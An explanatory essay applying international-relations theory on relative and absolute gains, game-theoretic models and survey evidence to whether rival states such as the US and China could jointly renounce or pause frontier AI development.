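# Relative and absolute gains in mutual renunciation of frontier AI

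## What it means to forgo frontier AI, alone or together

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the programmes that build their successors. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer legal questions and help to plan an experiment. Private companies build these systems, among them OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Alibaba and Tencent in China, so a state that wanted to forgo frontier AI would have to make its companies stop building new ones. The state could keep using the systems it already had, but it would fall further behind each year as the frontier moved.

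Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and a few legislators have asked governments for this kind of restraint. The usual objection is that a state that stops gives its rival the lead, but how much the state loses depends heavily on whether the rival stops too.

### Restraint and gain

Unilateral restraint means that a state stops or slows its frontier AI development while at least one rival continues. Mutual renunciation means that rival states all stop, each on condition that the others do. If two states stopped for separate reasons, such as a financial crisis in one and a change of government in the other, that would not be mutual renunciation, because neither would care much if the other resumed.

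Two ideas from international relations, absolute gain and relative gain, help describe what is at stake. A state's absolute gain is what it gains, regardless of what others gain. Its relative gain is its own gain minus its rival's, or minus the average gain of its rivals. Suppose new AI systems help laboratories in two rival states find the same number of new drugs. Each state has an absolute gain, and the relative gain is zero. If one state's systems can also break into the other's military networks, and the other cannot do the same, the first state has a relative gain as well. Scholars have long disputed how heavily governments weigh relative gains, and the political scientist Joseph Grieco included that weight in a formula.

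Frontier AI offers both relative and absolute gains. The positional component of its value comes from having more of it than rivals. The absolute component is what a state's own capability would bring even if rivals were equally capable, such as better medicine or faster growth. Some benefits also cross borders, because a drug or a published method is useful to people who had no part in developing it. A benefit that a state receives from a rival's AI development is called a spillover.

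### Pauses, slowdowns and permanent renunciation

People who call for a "stop" may want a pause, a permanent renunciation or a slowdown. A pause ends on a set date or when developers meet some condition. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. A permanent renunciation has no end date. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower rate.

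Some proposals fit more than one of these categories. In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. This is formally a pause, but it would be a permanent renunciation if the agreement never came. In November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for both an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

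Companies have already tried restraint on a small scale. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks from November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The pause was partial, because smaller research projects continued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a legal speed limit to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. OpenAI has slowed its internal work too, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

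The same reasoning about losses applies to a pause, a slowdown and a permanent renunciation, but the size of the losses differs. A six-month pause delays new medicines by about six months, and it lastingly damages a state's position only if a rival uses the time to gain a lead that the state cannot later close. The loss from a slowdown builds up month by month. A permanent renunciation forfeits everything that later systems would have brought.

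In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and his co-authors model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. If both pause, one of them still eventually wins, but does so safely, so the moratorium only postpones the prize. A permanent renunciation would deny the prize to both states, which would make the absolute loss larger and also end the contest over who gets there first.

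### Four outcomes for two states

If two states, A and B, each choose whether to continue or stop, there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them from A's side.

| Outcome | What A's own development brings | Where A stands against B |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | New systems and their benefits | Open: either may pull ahead |
| Only B stops | New systems and their benefits | A moves ahead |
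| Only A stops | Nothing new, apart from spillovers from B | A falls behind |
| Both stop | Nothing new | Roughly where A stood before |

The loss from restraint is always a difference between two of these rows. If B will continue whatever A does, A's loss from stopping is the value of "both continue" minus the value of "only A stops". If B will stop only if A does, A's loss is the value of "both continue" minus the value of "both stop". If B has already stopped, A's loss from keeping its side of the bargain is the value of "only B stops" minus the value of "both stop". An estimate of A's loss is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what B does.

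Whether a state should forgo frontier AI can depend on whether its rival will do the same. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine a United States that cares above all about its survival and is about to develop superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system, which would put human survival at risk. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, and it considers these equally bad. It therefore goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If it were certain that China would hold back too, the 20% would fall to zero while the 10% remained, and the United States should stop, even though its fears had not changed.

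Game theorists distinguish two situations here. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing even when the other has stopped, so both are tempted to cheat on an agreement to stop. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather stop if it could be sure the other had stopped, and continues only out of fear that it has not. The third sum above shows which situation A is in. A positive result means A is tempted to cheat, and a negative one means A would rather keep the agreement. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it would risk war, loss of control of the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

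Roussel and colleagues reach a more conditional answer. In their model, two evenly matched states will race if they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. As the expected harm from losing control rises, or the winner's advantage shrinks, pausing together becomes a stable choice. If the expected harm is high enough, each state would pause whatever the other did. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Both papers concern superintelligence. An ordinary new generation of models carries less of the danger that makes a state want to stop, so their conclusions do not automatically apply to frontier AI in general.

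The danger also means that a state gains less safety by forgoing frontier AI alone than by doing so with its rival, although what it gives up is unchanged. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public harm, one that falls on developer and rival alike. A state that stops alone therefore remains exposed to an accident in its rival's laboratories. If both stop, each avoids the other's accidents as well as its own.

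### How governments state the price

Public arguments often leave out what the rival would do. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying "Because then we will lose our edge to China", as Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported. President Donald Trump had voiced the same worry two days earlier, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

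Johnson's sentence is plausible as a comparison of "both continue" with "only A stops". It doesn't apply to "both stop", since China cannot take the lead with a programme it has shut down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the fear more exactly, reporting that American laboratories and policymakers expect a *unilateral* slowdown to cede the frontier to China. Johnson rejected a transnational agency for AI, but he also thought that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, needed to make commitments to one another.

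Trump has gone further and applied the objection to international rules in general. He has warned repeatedly that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to AFP's report on a summit in Shenzhen, *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. Rules that bound both countries would hold China back too, so his warning depends on a further premise, such as that China would cheat or that the United States would have lengthened its lead if both had gone on. Either premise could be true, and either would make a joint stop worse for Washington than the table suggests. Trump has still talked to Beijing, and he said after the summit that he and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

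### The thesis and its conditions

The thesis to be tested is that, if much of the value of frontier AI lies in being ahead, states that stop together forfeit little of the value of being ahead, while a state that stops alone forfeits all of it. If two states are level and both continue, each spends heavily, hoping to lead and fearing that it will fall behind, but neither gets ahead for long. If both stop, each gives up the hope of leading and loses the fear of falling behind. If only one stops, the other gets ahead at its expense. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest over a powerful military technology, because a truce preserves the existing balance of power. That truce would let both countries reach transformative AI at about the same time, so it is not a renunciation, but the same reasoning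 about position applies.

The thesis does not cover the absolute component. Both states lose the benefits of drugs that nobody discovers, regardless of any agreement between them. The same may be true of financial losses. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%, and a Chinese promise to stop as well would do little to reduce American shareholders' losses.

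The other half of the thesis, that a state which stops alone forfeits its whole position, holds best for a long or permanent stop and may be too strong for a slowdown by the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and that it would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow so closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have proven, and pick up ideas that leak. If American laboratories held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

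Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the lead more, though according to the article they probably would not eliminate it. Its argument seems sound for the restraint it describes, but it applies only to a leader. A follower that slows down has no lead to protect it, and a rival that keeps working will eventually overtake a leader that never resumes.

The thesis also depends on conditions that may or may not hold:

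- Governments must actually care about relative gains, because one that counted only its own medicine and growth would find stopping together no cheaper than stopping alone, and slightly dearer once it had allowed for lost spillovers.
- The positional component must be a large share of the whole, or else cheap restraint on that part will leave an expensive loss on the other.
- A state must be able to turn a lead into something it can take from a rival by force or threat, since otherwise falling behind is mostly a matter of pride and market share.
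- Every contender, meaning every state able to reach the frontier or to overtake a state that stops within the period of the agreement, has to take part, for a single one left outside puts all the others in the position of a state that stopped alone.
- The starting positions must be ones that both sides can live with, which is far from given when Chinese experts whom Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites see American calls for a slowdown as a way to preserve American dominance.
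- Each party must be able to detect a breakout, a secret or sudden return to development, early enough to answer it, and the cost of watching must not eat up what the agreement saves.
- No party's restraint may hang on a doubtful promise from somebody else, because if A stops only while B does, and B only while a third state C does, a decision in C can restart all three programmes.

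## The dispute over relative and absolute gains

Since the late 1970s, international relations scholars have argued about how much governments care who gains more from a deal. Realists explain what states do mainly by the danger states pose to one another, and they expect this danger to prevent many bargains. Liberal institutionalists accept much of this account but expect states to cooperate more often. Realists worry about bargains that leave one side ahead. Mutual renunciation between well-matched rivals might leave neither side ahead, so this worry applies less to its terms than to whether both sides will comply.

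### Why a state might refuse a deal that benefits it

Realists begin with anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any government above states rather than disorder. Kenneth Waltz built his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on this idea. A country under attack has no police to call. It can only defend itself and hope that its allies help, so each state must see to its own survival.

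The next premise is that a partner's larger gain may become a threat later, even if the partner means no harm now. A country that grows rich through trade can spend the money on weapons, and a friendly government can lose power to a hostile one. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Adam Smith's view that a neighbour's wealth is dangerous in war but advantageous in trade.

Realists conclude that states will refuse some deals that would make them better off. In a passage quoted in an Open University course on China and the United States, Waltz wrote that even large absolute gains for both sides would not produce cooperation as long as each feared how the other would use its new strength. According to the course, either country might pass up gains from trade because it worried about the other's security position.

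Institutionalists accept the premise of anarchy. But anarchy is a constant, as the teaching essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes, so it cannot explain why states accept one deal and refuse another. The argument therefore depends on the premise about the partner's gains. If a partner cannot use its larger gain against a state, the state has no security reason to refuse the deal.

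### Repeated dealings

In the 1980s Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that self-interested states could often cooperate without a world government. They saw cheating as the main obstacle and used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. In one version of the game, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. In a single round, both therefore defect and lose 5. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect, but only 3 if both always cooperate.

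Repetition alone does not secure that saving. If both players know that the third round is the last, nobody can punish cheating in it, so both cheat. Cooperating in the second round then brings no reward, so both cheat there too, and for the same reason in the first. Players can sustain cooperation only if they do not know which round will be the last. Each can then threaten never to cooperate again with a player who cheats. With these payoffs, cheating saves a player 1 in the current round and loses 4 in every later one, so cooperation pays as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in five.

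Keohane added institutions to this argument. In 1995, he and Lisa Martin wrote that institutions supply information, make agreements easier to reach and make commitments more credible. An inspectorate, for example, tells each party whether the other has complied, which it must know before it can carry out a threat to retaliate. Lieshout also points to reputation. A state may keep a promise it regrets so that others will believe its next one, especially if it has few potential partners. He thinks Axelrod and Keohane exaggerated when they called cheating endemic in world politics.

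All of this assumes another round, but according to the teaching essay, a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the victim cannot retaliate. If a lead in frontier AI allowed one state to disarm its rival, the threat of future punishment would not deter that state from cheating.

### Grieco's reply

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misread realism by assuming that states look only at their own payoffs and so have only cheating to fear. For a realist, anarchy means both that no court enforces treaties and that a state has no guarantee that another "will not try to kill you", as a reader's summary of the article puts it (*Grieco*, 2008).

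States face two obstacles to cooperation. A partner might cheat, or it might keep every promise and still gain more from the deal. Perfect inspection would remove only the first obstacle. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that their fundamental goal in any relationship is to prevent others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state wants to avoid falling behind, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

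He expressed the idea in a formula for a state's utility, the overall value that it places on an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's. The sensitivity coefficient, k, is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. The gap lowers the state's utility when the partner gets more and raises it when the state gets more. When k is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff, as the institutionalists assumed. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

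Suppose that without a deal A and B each get 2, and that with a deal A gets 3 and B gets 5. A's own payoff rises by half, but the deal opens a gap of 2 in B's favour, so the deal's utility to A is 3 − 2k. Having no deal is worth 2 to A whatever k is, because it leaves no gap. A therefore refuses once k exceeds 0.5. If k is 1, A values the deal at only 1. B's utility from the deal is 5 + 2k, so B always wants it.

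When A refuses, the two states together forgo 4 units. Repeating the game or adding inspections would not help, because A is not afraid that B will cheat. Game theorists call it deadlock when a player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, links it to a high k. B could still save the deal by giving A 1 unit. Each side would then have 4, and A would accept at any value of k. Relative gains are therefore most likely to block a deal when the parties cannot share out the benefits afterwards, for example when the benefit is military skill, which is harder to transfer than money.

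### What this means for an equal stop

If two states get the same payoff, W − V is zero and U equals V. Sensitivity to relative gains then has no effect on how either state values the outcome. This is true of any mutual renunciation or race that leaves both sides equally well off.

But k still matters, because it changes the value of cheating and of being cheated. The table applies Grieco's formula to the prisoner's dilemma above, with "stop" in place of "cooperate" and "continue" in place of "defect". The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the value of AI.

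| Outcome | A's utility if k = 0 | A's utility if k = 0.5 | A's utility if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both continue | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Only B stops | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Only A stops | −10 | −15 | −20 |

The first two rows do not change with k, so a move from a joint race to a joint stop is always worth 4 to A. The gap between the other two rows widens as k rises. If B has stopped, A gains 1 by cheating when k is zero and 11 when k is 1. If B continues, A loses 5 by stopping alone when k is zero and 15 when k is 1.

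A government that cares a great deal about relative gains therefore has no extra reason to object to the terms of an equal renunciation, but it has more reason to break the agreement and to fear that its rival will. Repeated dealings also become less effective at sustaining cooperation. The chance of another round must be at least 20% when k is zero, 60% when k is 0.5 and about 73% when k is 1.

A high k can also turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state that continues alone gets −3 rather than 0, because it might lose control of what it builds. If k is zero, A prefers a joint stop, worth −1, to cheating. But the value of cheating is −3 + 7k, so A prefers to cheat once k exceeds about 0.29. Katzke and Futerman's claim that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma thus depends on both how dangerous the race is and how much governments value being ahead. Their claim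 is most secure if the danger is a catastrophe that would destroy both states, since that would leave no gap between them.

The formula therefore supports part of the thesis that a state loses less by stopping jointly than by stopping alone. As k rises, a state loses more by stopping alone but no more by joining an equal stop. However, k does not measure the absolute component. If racing together brought each state a benefit of 5 instead of a loss of 5, a joint stop would leave each of them 6 worse off, however much they cared about position.

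Equal obligations can produce unequal payoffs. Suppose two states close their frontier AI programmes, but one has a much larger conventional army and the other had been counting on AI to make up the difference. The second state loses more from the same rule, so its concern about relative gains gives it a reason to reject the terms.

### Criticisms of the coefficient

Lieshout welcomes including a partner's payoff in a state's utility, but he argues that Grieco's formula contradicts Grieco's own words. Grieco had written that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or sharply limit its part in it, if it expects its partners to gain relatively more. Lieshout imagines a deal that brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. The first state would refuse under Grieco's verbal rule. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives it a utility of 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is positive, so it accepts. If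 the gap were only 1 unit, k would have to be very large for the state to refuse.

The contradiction is real, but it gives more reason to doubt the verbal rule than the formula. States that refused every unequal deal would sign very few treaties. It is more plausible that a state weighs the gap against its own gain and sometimes accepts an unequal deal.

Lieshout also complains that Grieco ignores the status quo. A state may resent an ally's larger gain and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. It may also turn down a deal from which it would gain more than its partner, because it prefers the status quo. The remedy is to apply the formula to the alternative as well as to the deal, as the worked example did. Suppose that an alliance gives A 3 and B 5, and that without it A gets −10 and B gets 0. The alliance is then worth 3 − 2k to A, and having no alliance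 is worth −10 − 10k, so A joins at any value of k. For frontier AI, the alternative to a joint stop is a race. A state that expects to lose that race badly may accept a stop that leaves it somewhat behind.

In place of k, Lieshout proposes a weighted average of a state's own payoff and the difference between the two payoffs:

λV + (1 − λ)(V − W), with λ between 0 and 1

When payoffs are certain, Lieshout's version ranks outcomes exactly as Grieco's formula does, although it looks like a different theory. λ equals 1/(1 + k), so a k of 1 corresponds to a λ of 0.5. Lieshout's version also has the fault he found in Grieco's, since it accepts the deal of 25 against 60 whenever λ is above about 0.58.

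More usefully, he describes when the weight changes. He expects states to mind gaps more when they are close in power and close to each other, and less when one is far stronger or when the international system is stable and predictable. If he is right, mutual renunciation faces a difficulty, because the evenly matched AI powers most likely to find equal terms are also the most likely to be strongly tempted to cheat.

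### A world in which only position counts

Some versions of realism consider only relative gains, so they treat every interaction as zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's loss. Open University's *China and the USA* gives economic growth as an example. If China's economy grows faster than America's, the American advantage shrinks, so China's gain is a loss for the United States even though both countries are richer.

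The political scientist James Fearon has pointed out that when states care only about relative gains, fear of relative gains cannot deprive them of a bargain that both would have liked. If A cares only about V − W and B only about W − V, their utilities add up to zero in every outcome, so no deal can make both happier. Grieco's formula avoids this objection because it keeps V as a separate term. In the example of A and B, the deal would make both states materially better off, and A's refusal forgoes gains that both value.

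Fearon's point also limits the case for mutual renunciation. A state that cared only about position would be indifferent between racing and stopping if it stayed level with its rival either way. It would gain nothing from stopping together, and it would cheat whenever it could. States need some absolute gain to want the agreement, such as avoiding the expense of the race or the danger of an accident.

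### Does the concern depend on circumstances?

Keohane did not deny that states sometimes worry about relative gains, but he replied to Grieco that the worry matters mainly when a partner could later use today's advantage to do harm. In 1995 he and Martin went further. They wrote that institutionalist theory "shows under what conditions realist propositions are valid" and concluded that institutionalism could claim to subsume realism. The teaching essay gives this claim little weight, because realists could accept much of what Keohane and Martin say about institutions and would explain it no better.

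The remaining disagreement between Keohane and Grieco is narrower than their language suggests. Both accept that states' sensitivity to relative gains varies. Grieco insists that it never reaches zero, while Keohane thinks states can often ignore relative gains. Both would presumably expect two military rivals to care strongly about relative gains when bargaining over a technology with military uses.

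Others used formal models to work out when relative gains impede cooperation. Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that they impede cooperation between two states, but less so as the number of states grows. Robert Powell derived the concern with relative gains from the possibility that one state will use force against another. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993) is an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal. In it, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

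Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, suggests that Grieco's formula may be a "reduced form", a shorthand that omits the intermediate steps of a longer model. In such a model, a state might care only about its own present and future payoffs, and dislike a gap in gains today because the gap will reduce its own payoffs later. Powell denies that every model needs a separate term for relative gains, and he doubts that Grieco saw his formula as a shorthand.

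If an estimate of V already includes what a stronger rival will later take, subtracting k(W − V) counts the same loss twice. In the table, the −10 for a state that stops alone may already include some of the harm its rival could do with a lead. If it does, the figures for higher values of k exaggerate the loss from stopping alone and the temptation to cheat.

### Is "absolute or relative" a poor question?

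*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws on Powell and the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner to argue that the debate is poorly framed. One argument, from bargaining theory, is that when two states divide something both want, such as territory, a better share for one is a worse share for the other, so all gains are relative. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed the existing line along their disputed border. The essay counts this as a relative loss for India, which got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

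That is true of the division itself, but it leaves out what the parties save by agreeing. A border agreement that prevents a war can leave both countries better off than they would have been without it, even though neither gains land. The essay calls such later benefits dividends rather than absolute gains, but a government deciding whether to sign has to count them whatever they are called. In a mutual renunciation, the money each side saves by not racing is one such benefit.

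The essay's other argument, taken from Powell, is more persuasive. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it faces many competitors or none, and they attribute the difference in its behaviour to its situation. Realists and institutionalists, by contrast, attributed different preferences to states and then argued about which were correct. Powell would treat concern for relative gains as something to explain, for example by how easily one state can attack another.

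The two approaches imply different effects of better defences on an agreement on frontier AI. If governments dislike falling behind because a rival could use its lead to attack or threaten them, better defences would reduce both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated. Much of that temptation would remain if governments dislike falling behind for its own sake.

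## Evidence that states and citizens weigh relative gains

If governments dislike falling behind for its own sake, they should resist deals that favor the other side, whether it is a friend or an enemy. If they dislike it because a stronger rival could hurt them, they should resist such deals far more when the other side is an enemy. Researchers have looked for both patterns, mostly in trade. Trade deals differ from an agreement to stop building AI because both sides usually gain from trade and neither gives up a possible weapon. But trade is easier to study, since governments make many trade deals and a pollster can explain one to the public in two sentences.

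### Disputes between allies

Grieco followed his 1988 article with a book, *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), in which he looked for concern about relative gains where it seemed unlikely, between the United States and the European Community. Most of the Community's members were American military allies. In the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1979, the two sides had agreed on codes to limit barriers to imports other than tariffs, such as product standards that favour domestic firms. Some of the codes worked better than others in the 1980s. Grieco concluded that the Community held back where it expected the United States to gain more, and that fear of cheating could not explain the difference.

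A few codes and one pair of partners are too little evidence for a firm conclusion. European firms that stood to lose business to American competitors had their own reasons to lobby against a code, and a government protecting them would have behaved much as Grieco describes. Negotiators also complain of unequal gains to get better terms, even when they would accept the terms on offer.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy in aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Japan too was an ally, but its firms were catching up with or overtaking American ones. In 1989 Washington reopened a deal to develop a fighter jet with Japan, in order to limit the technology that Japan would receive. It also pressed Japan to let American firms compete for government satellite orders. Some officials and companies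 wanted public money to help American firms catch up in high-definition television, but the White House refused.

Mastanduno found "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in American policymaking (quoted in Yeung and Quek, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, 2022). The television case suggests that officials can worry about a rival's gains without acting on that worry. The satellite case is ambiguous because access to Japanese orders would have increased American firms' sales, which a government that cared only about absolute gains would also have wanted.

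Both authors chose to study issues that governments were already disputing. Their work is good evidence that concern about relative gains can arise between allies, at least in advanced industries. It doesn't show how often the concern arises, because it leaves out the many deals that nobody disputed.

### Trade within and across alliances

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield avoided that problem in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993) by using trade figures for the major powers over 80 years, starting in 1905. They found that two countries traded more when they were allies, after allowing for factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. The effect was stronger when two blocs divided the world than when there were several great powers.

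Gowa and Mansfield explained this by an externality, an effect of a deal on something outside it, in this case security. An ally that grows rich through trade makes a state safer, and an enemy that does so makes it less safe. On this account a state may welcome an ally's larger gain, so the result fits Powell's view of the concern with relative gains better than it fits a fixed dislike of falling behind.

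But trade figures don't show why countries traded. Governments that get on well tend to sign both alliances and trade treaties. Private firms also avoid markets that a war might close, and they do so to protect their own income, whatever they think of the balance of power.

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argued that security fears would not hold back economic cooperation after the Cold War. He reasoned that a state can seldom make itself safer by trading less where alliances shift. He also expected trade to give the countries that most threatened each other little advantage over one another. He warned that economic conflict could turn a possible enemy into a real one. His forecast now looks too confident for the United States and China, which were in a trade war by 2018. His warning still applies, because a state that refuses a deal out of fear of its rival may give the rival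 more reason for hostility.

### Asking citizens

Survey experiments give more direct evidence about motives. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the same proposal, so any difference in the average answers must come from the wording or from chance.

In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) concluded that the importance people attach to relative gains varies with their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. In one experiment, he asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, whether they would support a trade agreement that led to small economic gains by the United States "but major economic gains by" another country. He varied the country at random. According to Yeung and Quek, people were more likely to support the agreement when the other country was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan.

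Military hostility alone cannot explain that ordering, because Japan was an American ally and Russia had the only nuclear arsenal comparable to America's. Respondents may have been thinking about economic competition, in which Japan was a much more serious rival than Russia. The question also always gave the other country the larger gain, so opposition to any trade with China would have looked the same as opposition to China gaining more.

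Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) wrote twelve scenarios that varied whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, whether it was rich or poor, and how large the American share of the gains was. Yeung and Quek report that a sizable proportion of the respondents reasoned much as realists expect states to. These respondents most favoured restricting trade when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy.

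Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested whether Americans would rather see a trading partner lose. They surveyed a random sample of American adults in October 2013 and showed 2,350 of them a proposed trade policy that December. In one version, the United States gained jobs and the partner lost them; in another, both countries gained jobs; and in a third, only the partner did.

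When the United States gained, respondents did not seem to care on average what happened to the partner. Mean support in the two versions was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Americans cared far more about their own country's jobs, and their support was 69% higher on average when the United States gained. When one American lost a job and 1,000 people abroad found one, only 22% were in favour.

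The averages combine two groups that responded in opposite ways. Mutz and Kim measured each person's social dominance orientation, which is how strongly someone prefers hierarchy between groups to equality. People below the median liked the policy better when both countries gained, and people above it liked the policy better when the partner lost. The half of the sample who had said earlier that trade helps one country and hurts the other also preferred the partner to lose. Social dominance orientation and this belief about trade were almost uncorrelated, and each had an effect when Mutz and Kim controlled for the other.

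This is weaker evidence of concern about relative gains than it first appears. The experiment included no deal in which both countries gained but the partner gained more, so respondents never had to choose between a higher income for the United States and a better position relative to its partner. Respondents also believed that the United States gained more when its partner lost. Some may therefore have disliked the deal in which both gained because they thought it brought fewer American jobs, which is a concern about absolute gains.

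### A test during the trade war

Yeung and Quek also object that a policy eliminating foreigners' jobs puts the United States ahead but does harm, and reluctance to do harm could cancel a wish to be ahead. In August 2018 they tried to separate the two motives in a study of 1,733 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Some respondents read that the United States would remove limits on imports, which would benefit both Americans and the citizens of its partner, either China or an unnamed "Country X". Others read that it would impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner's citizens. About half of the "remove" group also read that the partner's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans, and about half of the "impose" group also read that the partner's citizens would lose significantly more than Americans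 gained. Everyone rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favor).

| Policy and partner | Support without the extra sentence | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 (p = 0.0004) |
| Remove limits, Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 (p = 0.08) |
| Impose limits, China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 (p = 0.006) |
| Impose limits, Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 (p = 0.0001) |

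The first row is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that people will turn against a beneficial deal because a rival benefits more. Average support fell by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect, but stayed above the midpoint of the scale. The proportion of people in favour fell by about 11 percentage points. In Grieco's terms, the respondents behaved as if k was above zero but usually too small to make them refuse.

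The results for import limits were the opposite. Heavier Chinese losses made the policy less popular, even though they would have put the United States further ahead. Yeung and Quek attribute this to concern for foreigners, and some of the written answers support this. Fear of retaliation, which they treated as a separate category when they sorted those answers, is another possible explanation. In either case, not wanting to fall behind China did not lead respondents to favor harming it regardless of the consequences.

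People who do paid tasks online are not a random sample of Americans, but the main results held when the authors reweighted the data to match the population. A larger limitation is that respondents who reject a deal because China gains more do not lose the income that the deal would have brought.

### A fixed taste or a response to rivals?

These findings do not fit well with the idea that everyone has the same preference for relative gains. If everyone did, Mutz and Kim would not have found so many people who preferred both countries to gain, and the allies in Gowa and Mansfield's study would have had no special reason to trade with each other.

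Japan is evidence against the view that states and citizens worry about relative gains only when the other country is hostile. American officials worried about Japanese gains in the 1980s even though Japan was an ally, and Rousseau's respondents were as wary, or nearly as wary, of a deal that favoured Japan as of one that favoured China.

The comparison between China and Country X is also less decisive than it looks. Support fell by 0.42 more for China, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.26. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Country X also can't be treated as a friendly country, because respondents knew nothing about it and could imagine it however they liked.

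The evidence better fits a concern that grows with any rivalry, including commercial rivalry between allies in advanced industries. This concern also varies considerably between people. Mutz and Kim measured social dominance two to three months before their experiment, using a scale with no reference to any country, so some people probably do have a general preference for being ahead. Yeung and Quek found that the concern about China was strongest among nationalists, with a similar pattern among hawks and Republicans.

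This matters for any agreement that has to outlast a government. An election could make a state care more about its relative position, and so more tempted to cheat, even if its rival had done nothing new. The United States and China are currently military and commercial rivals in AI, so it would be unwise to assume that k is low in either country.

It remains uncertain whether findings about citizens apply to states. Officials know more than survey respondents and face the consequences of a refusal. But they also answer to voters, and American politicians evidently believe that voters like to hear about winning. Yeung and Quek quote Joe Biden's 2020 promise to use tariffs "to win", and Mutz and Kim note that both major presidential candidates opposed major trade agreements in 2016.

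### What a survey on AI would have to ask

None of these experiments concerned AI, and all of them sampled Americans. They also varied what a partner gained from a deal, whereas the case for mutual renunciation depends on what a rival does. If the thesis is right, people should accept a stop much more readily when the rival stops too. A poll on whether the United States should pause AI development cannot test this if it leaves respondents to guess what China would do. Someone who answers "no" may oppose a unilateral pause but support a joint one.

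An experiment could test how much a rival's restraint matters to the public by telling half the respondents that China will continue developing frontier AI and the other half that inspectors have confirmed that China has stopped. Researchers would then compare support for stopping between the two halves. The second half would need to hear about the inspectors because doubts about Chinese honesty would otherwise lower support for a joint stop.

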